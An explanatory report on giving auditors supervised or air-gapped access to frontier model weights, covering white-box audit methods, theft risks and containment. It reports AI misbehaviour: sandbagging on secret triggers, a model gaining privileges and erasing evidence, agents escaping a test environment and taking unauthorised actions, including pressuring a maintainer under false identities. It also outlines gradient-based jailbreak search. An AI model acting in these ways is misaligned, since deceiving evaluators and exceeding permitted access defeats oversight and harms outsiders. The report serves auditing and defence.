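# Supervised on-site and air-gapped access to frontier model weights for auditors

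## What on-site access to model weights means and why it is proposed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a few companies, the developers, build them. Outside auditors, also called evaluators or assessors, test the models for dangerous abilities and check the developers' claims about safety. Most of them work remotely, sending the model inputs over a network and studying its outputs. Some tests require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, but developers guard these closely.

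One proposed answer is on-site access, in which vetted auditors travel to a site the developer controls, work with the weights under supervision, and leave without a copy. A related proposal is to put the weights on an air-gapped computer, which has no network connection to any system outside its isolated environment.

### What weights are

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The developer sets the weights through training, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. Training a frontier model takes months and thousands of specialised chips, and the finished weights are stored as a set of files.

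Anyone who copies those files and has code to run them has a copy of the model that needs no further training and performs exactly as the original does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) explains that anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run the model, inspect it or fine-tune it (train it further, which changes the weights, for example to bring out abilities it does not normally show). A thief with a closed model's weights could do the same.

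The files are large but portable. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one or two bytes each, they take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Activations and gradients also matter for audits. Activations are the intermediate results a model computes while it processes an input, so they vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. Gradients measure how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the output.

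### Degrees of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them in a way that several later papers adopt. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as some activations or the probability the model assigns to each word. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

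*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned this vocabulary into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines a depth of model access, an amount of background information and a length of time, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | Information from the developer | Time |
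|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it, read its written reasoning, try versions saved during training or trained without refusals, switch safety filters on and off | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune it on the auditor's own data, change how it picks words, see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also see all activations and gradients, fine-tune towards a goal the auditor defines mathematically, examine the safety filters directly | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

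The levels are an interpretation of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that the Code allows other readings. In January 2026, they considered AL2 within reach of frontier companies but not AL3, since by their account no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

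Definitions of grey-box and white-box access vary. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box or de facto white-box access. Hurel and colleagues extend white-box to cover training data and development documents. The AL3 list, though it grants deep access, does not include reading or copying the weight files. An agreement to give an auditor "white-box access" therefore does not establish what the auditor may do unless it also names the permitted operations.

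### Why depth and security conflict

One reason to give auditors access to a model's weights is that querying the model can miss dangerous behaviour. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds no such behaviour may have asked the wrong questions. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

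But each person who gains such access could steal the weights, mishandle them or be tricked by an attacker. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) places weights in the category of information with the highest security risk. It notes that withholding this category even from a company's own auditors prevents them from providing assurance about the model itself, while giving them full access increases exposure. For external auditors, Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the access they need to do their job.

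Developers worry that auditors could leak what they remember, as well as what they copy. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

A developer that sends auditors a model's activations but keeps the weights may still expose the weights. A typical step inside a layer computes *z* = *Wx*, where *x* is the list of numbers going in, *W* the table of weights and *z* the result. If *x* has *n* entries, an auditor who records *x* and *z* in full for *n* independent inputs can solve for *W* using simultaneous equations. Casper and colleagues warn of reconstruction from this kind of data. They also note that a small subset of the actual weights would probably reveal little. They therefore consider a ban on sharing weights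 neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the model safe. On-site reviews need to guard detailed internals too, which is easier if the data never leave the room.

How often does an audit really need such depth? Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure it. They trained small neural networks, or probes, to act as auditors, and varied how far into a target model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

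- For estimating how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries and larger probes mattered more than a view of the internals.
- For catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, internal access was decisive.
- For detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, only the first hidden layer of access was crucial, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie the probe had not met in training.

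This is good evidence against demanding full access for every audit. It is weaker evidence for frontier models, which are much larger than any model in the experiments, and it doesn't cover tests that alter the weights, because the probes only read outputs and activations.

### The supervised room and the air-gapped machine

In an on-site review, the auditors work on the developer's premises, under its supervision and on its equipment. The weights can stay on the servers that already hold them, so the review need not create another copy. Staff can see who enters and what they bring, and can check notes, figures and files before they leave the site, a step known as output review. The computers may still have network connections. For example, a session in a locked room can run on the same cluster that the developer's engineers normally use.

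An air gap removes a machine's connections to outside networks, so a remote attacker has no network route to it and an auditor at the keyboard cannot send a file out over one. For a frontier model, the isolated environment is a group of servers connected to each other but not to the outside. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of them just to hold its weights. Somebody also has to carry the weights in, usually as a new copy that must be guarded during the review and erased afterwards.

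On-site review depends on who runs the site and who supervises the visit, while an air gap depends on keeping the machine disconnected from outside networks, whether it is in the developer's building, a government laboratory or the auditor's own office. Supervision mainly protects against a visitor copying the weights onto a portable drive, and an air gap mainly against an intruder on the network. A developer can combine the two, and probably should for weights, though an auditor could still remember how the model works.

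### How the proposal developed

Casper and colleagues argued for on-site access in 2024, when voluntary outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of black-box queries. They described three kinds of safeguard, including a physical one: a secure research environment at the developer's facilities, where auditors could have unrestricted white-box access. They expected this to be more flexible and efficient than remote access and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose 300 or more inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites in person.

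As a technical safeguard, Casper and colleagues proposed a research interface that would let auditors run white-box procedures remotely while the parameters stayed on the developer's servers. In one variant, auditors would build their tests on a mock model they could fully access, then submit them to run on the real one. The legal safeguards came from financial auditing: confidentiality training, non-disclosure clauses, clear terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues thought such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly what a developer already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They were less sure that, without outside legal backing, a company could enforce its rules as firmly on auditors as on its own staff.

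A year later, Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". They objected on political grounds, since AI has no counterpart to the IAEA and governments may see foreign inspectors as an intrusion or as spies. These problems are a serious obstacle to an international inspection regime, but a much weaker one to a company inviting auditors of its own choosing. Tlaie and Farrell recommended voluntary visits in the meantime.

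The 2026 papers treat secure access more as a practical matter. Charnock and colleagues list measures from other industries, including document review rooms, escorts, personnel screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. They conclude that developers can probably manage the security risks. This conclusion rests on analogy because nobody had tried this kind of white-box access on a closed frontier model.

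*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. White-box access to all models appears at the third level, and only the fourth explicitly includes the ability to inspect weights. Brundage and colleagues judged that, at the time of writing, the third level was very difficult to reach and the fourth was infeasible. They recommended the second level, with grey-box access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

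For sensitive material, they suggest either monitored company devices or work on the developer's premises under controlled conditions. They compare this to the "clean rooms" of corporate mergers, isolated environments in which a restricted team examines confidential data. They also say a secure environment should prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. This is hard to reconcile with supervised access, in which the developer watches the auditors. To do both, security staff would have to control what goes in and out while the people who build the model are kept away from the auditors' screens.

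Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, match security controls to the type of access an evaluator receives and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their principles include time limits and giving each evaluator only the access the task requires. By that logic, a supervised room makes sense for the deepest tests but would be excessive for ordinary queries.

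### Presence is not access to weights

An auditor can work on a developer's premises without having access to the weights, or even to the model. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved in the breach. They therefore had less access to that model than an auditor with an ordinary remote connection to it would have had.

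The phrase "employee-level access" also needs care, because it may not include access to weights. In October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The article reports that model architecture was off limits and does not mention weights.

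## What an auditor can test with the weights

Most white-box tests use an altered copy of the model or something the weights produce, such as activations or gradients, so the auditor seldom has to open the weight files. Five kinds of work matter most for safety audits: fine-tuning, reading activations with small classifiers, tracing features inside the model, searching for inputs with gradients, and comparing two checkpoints (copies saved at different moments in training).

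### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

A model may have a dangerous ability and still fail a test for it. Safety training may have taught it to refuse, or it may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real level. To find out, an auditor prepares correct worked answers to the same kind of task, trains a copy of the model on them and runs the test again. A large jump in its score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability, since a few examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch.

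*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which auditors took a task the target model struggled with, had a stronger model solve it, and trained the target on that one solution many times. They used only one example because they expected that more would also improve honest models, making the comparison useless.

### Reading activations with probes

An auditor can train a probe to judge from a model's activations whether, for example, the model is lying. Training requires activations from cases where the answer is already known. Taylor and colleagues describe auditors who told the model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, and recorded its activations in both roles. The simplest probe gives each list of activations *h* a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. Training sets the numbers *w* and *b* so that dishonest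 cases score high and honest ones low. The auditor then runs the probe on activations from a real test and looks for high scores.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to activations improves lie detection. They rated each probe by the chance that it scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 100 transcripts with activations from one hidden layer reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 reached by probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without hidden-layer activations. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training examples but only 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor cannot know in advance which kind of lie to train for, so low probe scores on a model's replies are weak evidence that the model is honest.

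### Tracing features inside the model

Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features: *h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …, where most of the amounts *a* are zero. The auditor labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then checks which features appear during a test. The auditor can also test whether a feature affects the answer by adding it to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, a technique called steering.

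A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. One model turns activations into text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports two uses in audits of Anthropic's models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. In the other audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

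Bazzani and Mossing also warn that the descriptions often contain false claims and take too much compute to produce for every word of a long transcript. In their experiments, they built the tool from copies of the audited model. For a closed model, such a tool would contain altered versions of the weights, so it would need the same protection as the weights.

### Searching for inputs with gradients

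To test a safeguard, an auditor can start with a request that the model refuses and an answer that it should never give. The auditor can use the weights to compute a gradient, which shows which small changes to the input would make that answer more likely. A program repeatedly makes one of these changes and recomputes the gradient, trying far more possibilities than someone guessing at phrasings could. If the search succeeds, it produces a specific input that breaks the safeguard, and anyone with access to the model can check the result by running that input.

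Some attacks alter the model's activations instead of its input text. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that these attacks reveal weaknesses that black-box sampling misses. The results are harder to interpret, because there may be no text a user could type that would produce the altered activations. A successful attack shows that the model can still produce the harmful answer, but it doesn't show that a user could obtain it.

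### Comparing two checkpoints

When a developer updates a model that auditors have already examined, comparing the old and new versions can show the auditors where to look. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran 10,000 passages of web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one version's middle-layer activations from the other's at the start of each passage, averaged the differences and translated the result into likely words. If those words relate to the purpose of the fine-tuning, the comparison has revealed that purpose.

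*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an AI agent used such comparisons to infer the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting alone allowed. The method suits narrow changes. Two checkpoints separated by months of general training differ in many ways at once, so an auditor would probably learn much less from the average difference between them.

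### The access each test needs

| Test | Least access that suffices | What the raw weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A service that trains a copy on the auditor's examples and lets the auditor query it | Free choice of training method |
| Probes | Activations for inputs the auditor chooses | Little, if the interface shows every layer |
| Tracing features | Activations in bulk; for steering, the ability to change them during a run | The option of building tools from copies of the model |
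| Gradient search | Gradients for inputs the auditor chooses, over many runs | The option of running any search program directly |
| Comparing checkpoints | Activations from both versions on the same texts | Direct subtraction of one set of weights from the other |

Only fine-tuning needs write access to the weights, and auditors can fine-tune a separate copy, so the model that customers use doesn't change. In principle, the remote research interface that Casper and colleagues proposed could provide everything in the middle column, but auditors would then depend on the developer to build it and run the right model behind it. With the raw weights, auditors can use methods that the developer did not anticipate.

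### What blinded auditors found

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four investigating teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues attribute success to having access to the weights and training data, and report that the team limited to remote queries failed.

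This result is limited evidence that auditors need weights, though it is often cited as proof. Only one team worked without weights, and that team also lacked the training data, which may have mattered as much or more. Auditors given weights but no training data would not be working under the same conditions as the successful teams.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave its auditors a harder problem. Taylor and colleagues report that a red team of three or four people prepared five models for the final game, and two of them sandbagged. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tests, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. Each performed at full strength when its input contained a secret trigger, which for Oak was the number of spaces that indented a list of tools. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits,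 such as piling up double negatives, to cause false alarms.

A blue team of similar size received the weights and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one model out of five correctly. It was more than 90 per cent sure that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and it named Cedar as the only one fit for release. (Taylor and colleagues suspect that the scoring rules led the team to exaggerate its confidence.)

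The second phase added fine-tuning and 80 person-hours. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single worked answer raised the team's estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent, which was correct. But the team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, and classified two of the five models correctly. When Taylor and colleagues later applied the same training to Oak, its score on those challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. The secret trigger raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain from training would have overstated the extent of Oak's sandbagging.

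Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. This may be enough for a test of dangerous abilities, since the auditor mainly needs to know what the model can do. But training on a different test did not expose selective sandbagging, and training the model not to refuse had no effect. Auditors therefore need correct answers to the dangerous task itself, and those answers could themselves be sensitive.

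Activations alone helped the blue team less than they could have. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the team largely ignored them because it could not establish that the probes were measuring deception. Its caution was reasonable, since the same kind of probe also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options in an honest model.

### Models that recognise tests

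*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception, argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result may not show how it normally behaves. Auditors can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research concludes that auditors need to see and alter the model's internal states, and should assume that test recognition affects every black-box result.

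The best evidence that awareness of a test can improve a model's behaviour comes from a project that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers tested this directly by editing o3's reasoning and measuring how often the model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

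The evidence for unwritten awareness is weaker. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found signs of written awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent and unwritten awareness at 6.5 per cent. In other work with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness in 16 per cent of descriptions, even though the model never mentioned a test. The 6.5 and 16 per cent figures depend on tools that can misread activations, so they are better treated as a reason to investigate than as measured rates.

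Even if Apollo Research is right, auditors would not need to hold the weights. Apollo Research asks for unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the steering tools developers use to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. An interface could supply all of these. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for the more sensitive kinds of access.

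### The case for black-box tests

Harm to the public depends on how the complete system behaves, including its filters, instructions and tools. A black-box test measures that behavior directly, whereas an auditor who finds a pattern in the activations must still show how it connects to harm. Black-box evidence is also easier to check, because a transcript of a model helping with an attack needs little interpretation.

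*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. This partly addresses Apollo Research's concern, since a model in ordinary use has less reason to treat a request as a test. Such evidence requires no special access, but much of it arrives only after release, when a dangerous ability may already have done damage.

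Black-box methods have also done well in direct comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run could count as a success if any one guess was right.

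With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without any view of the internals. In that tool, another AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with the stronger kind.

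Both approaches helped the agent find one hidden behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. In models trained on documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features suggested asking about regulation. With varied openings and without access to the model's internals, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues also observed that the agent often failed to benefit from useful evidence because it overlooked the evidence, followed up noise or didn't turn what it had found into the right guess.

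Two other 2026 studies also found that the value of internals varies. *Pando* compared methods on 720 models, each with a hidden decision rule. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit 163 models with planted biases in medical answers, and the agent could always question the model. All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them, steering the model towards honesty, made it worse at finding age bias.

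False alarms explain some of these losses. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Written descriptions of activations carry a similar risk. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a monitoring model scored true and false descriptions. The true description always scored higher than descriptions of other activations, but it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one to four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

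Black-box tests also produce false alarms. In the UK game, the blue team was 95 per cent sure that one model was sandbagging, but it was a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a larger model to perform better and took its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. An auditor with both kinds of access can at least check the findings from one against the other, for example by trying to produce the behaviour that a suspicious feature suggests.

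### From prepared models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than those at the frontier. The sandbagging models in the UK game and the main targets in *AuditBench* had 70 billion parameters, about a fourteenth as many as Kimi K2, and Wang and colleagues' medical models had 8 billion. The faults were also artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are easy to read in the activations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with a secret trigger may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons. They also barred the red team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, which a dishonest developer could do.

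These differences suggest that white-box methods and fine-tuning would do worse on real faults, but other evidence suggests the opposite. Planting a behaviour can damage a model and make its internals less informative. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method and found that a simple tool for translating activations into words tended to improve most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. Some of *Pando*'s poor results for white-box tools may therefore come from damaged test models. But among models with a planted gender bias, those that kept more of their chat quality revealed less.

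A more capable model can also leave less hidden knowledge for an auditor to find. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the period of a book or the native language of a writer, and it usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add.

Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview show that white-box tools can produce useful leads on frontier models. But nobody had planted a known fault in those models for the auditors to find, so no one can count what the tools missed.

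## What could be stolen, leaked or let loose

Each kind of access that auditors need exposes the developer to different losses. To map these losses, Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 for AI engineers, evaluators, and specialists in cybersecurity and policy, including people from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and has its own weights to protect, but Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions on access.

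### Seven categories of risk

The taskforce sorted the dangers into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by removing its safeguards or planting a hidden trigger.
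- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards with crafted inputs, which leave the model unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through human or technical error.
- **Credential compromise:** an outsider obtains an auditor's login details.
- **Access persistence:** an auditor's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases did not involve auditors, and their example of access persistence, a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public, fits accidental exposure better.

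*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a case closer to outside auditing. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A supervised room offers some protection against this, because a login that works only at a terminal in the room is of little use to someone elsewhere.

### How the risks vary with access

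Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. High means that the access is a main route to the loss, which would be much harder to cause without it. Medium means that it helps but is not the main route, and low means that it contributes only indirectly. These are their ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most in a weight review, with ordinary queries for comparison. A dash marks combinations they consider not applicable.

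| Risk | Ordinary queries | Reading weights and activations | Changing weights or activations | Seeing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
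| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – |

Even ordinary queries carry a medium risk of theft. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models into its own. Keeping auditors away from the weights therefore does not rule out every form of copying.

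Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access. Even if auditors fine-tune only a separate copy, a copy trained not to refuse dangerous requests would be more useful to a criminal than the original, and it could be stolen at any time until the developer erases it.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of credential compromise and access persistence as high for anyone who can reach the servers on which a model runs. An on-site auditor may have nearly that much access when working on the developer's ordinary cluster, but not necessarily when using a separate, isolated machine.

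Some of the missing ratings are debatable. For example, Hurel and colleagues give no rating for access persistence when an auditor can only read the model's internals, yet someone whose account stayed open could read later checkpoints. They call all the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them as evidence accumulates. The ratings also describe the access before the developer adds any safeguards, so they don't measure how much risk remains in a well-run room.

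Other attempts to rate these risks have the same limitation. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, maps risks to people and society against degrees of access to a model. It also relies on working groups, interviews and a survey of experts. If the two matrices agree, that may only show that experts share the same assumptions.

One engagement can combine several kinds of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI offered outside assessors checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor who received all three would have material relevant to both theft and reconstruction, which call for different precautions.

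### Bulky weights and portable know-how

A secure room can contain model weights more easily than knowledge of a training method or a model's architecture. Weights are bulky, whereas a description of a method or architecture can fit on a page or in someone's memory.

At one byte per weight, a weight file for Kimi K2 would be about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Dividing that number by a connection's speed in bits per second gives the time needed to send the file. The table compares this with the time needed to send a page of notes, which is about 3 kilobytes.

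| Speed of connection | Whole weight file | One page of notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | Far less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | About a fortieth of a second |
| 1 kilobit a second | 266 years | 24 seconds |

Printing the weights would take about 350 million pages. Even a one-megabit-per-second connection that ran continuously and unnoticed for four weeks would carry less than a third of the file. A thief might settle for a less precise version of the model at half or a quarter of the size, but copying it would still take weeks at this speed.

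Someone needs a storage device or a fast connection to steal a whole model. Guards can search for a device, and technicians can remove the connection or limit how much data passes over it. The model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, so searching people at the door matters as much as restricting the network.

Such measures do much less to protect know-how. Output review can stop a weight file because of its size, but a reviewer has to read and understand a page of notes to see that it gives away a training method. Checks on paper and files don't cover what an auditor remembers. In a pilot review at OpenAI in summer 2026, outside evaluators worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This kept the files in the building but could not stop the evaluators from remembering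 what they had learned.

The two secrets are also useful to different people. Anyone with enough chips to run the model could use stolen weights. A training method is worth most to a company or state that can afford to train its own frontier model, because using the method still takes chips, data and months of work. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The alleged theft concerned knowledge of how to build and run such systems, and Hurel and colleagues cite it as an example of capability reconstruction. They note that the available details do not show whether it led anyone to replicate a model.

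The main way to protect know-how is to limit what auditors see. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers approve access on a need-to-know basis, divide systems into compartments, and back these limits with contract terms against competing work. Many tests still work under such limits. For instance, an auditor can train a probe on activations without knowing how the developer chose its training data. But the teams that found the hidden objective in the game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had the training data as well as the weights, so withholding training data could make some faults harder to find.

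### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of weights followed a release to outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers its language model LLaMA, including the weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. The following month, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files soon spread through file-sharing networks. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

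LLaMA was small by current standards. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending a copy at one gigabit a second takes around 17 minutes.

Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That describes Meta's part, but whoever posted the link presumably meant to share the files. Meta had checked who could receive the weights, then let the recipients download them, so one careless or dishonest person was enough to leak them. Meta could not recall the copies. On-site access removes this weakness because the auditors never take a copy away.

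Some observers welcomed wider access to LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that open release brings more benefit than harm. It also predicted that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers followed Meta's rules. As an example of such restraint, it cited a Stanford team that had trained a version of LLaMA, called Alpaca, to follow instructions and was withholding the weights while consulting Meta.

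The article's main concerns about misuse were spam, scams and propaganda. Frontier models in 2026 can also find and exploit flaws in computer systems, so the effects of the LLaMA leak are a poor guide to what would happen if their weights got out.

### Containing the model under test

A model can also cause damage during a test without anyone stealing it. Many tests use AI agents, models that can run programs and take long series of actions with little human help. An agent that can get out of its test environment may act on real systems. Hurel and colleagues recognise misbehaviour by the model as a source of risk, but their categories deal mainly with what people do. Two incidents during external evaluations, which came to light in July 2026, showed why the room has to contain the model too.

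One occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a hacking exercise described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had to find their way through simulated computer networks. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker might, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

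In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a single run. The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five. This is too little evidence to establish how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online.

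AISI emphasises that the agents did not break out of their test environment, because AISI had given them internet access. It had not told them to avoid using that access against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions, so better wording would not have been a sufficient safeguard.

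The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI might have intervened sooner with a system monitoring the exercise in real time, which it did not have. It acknowledges that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

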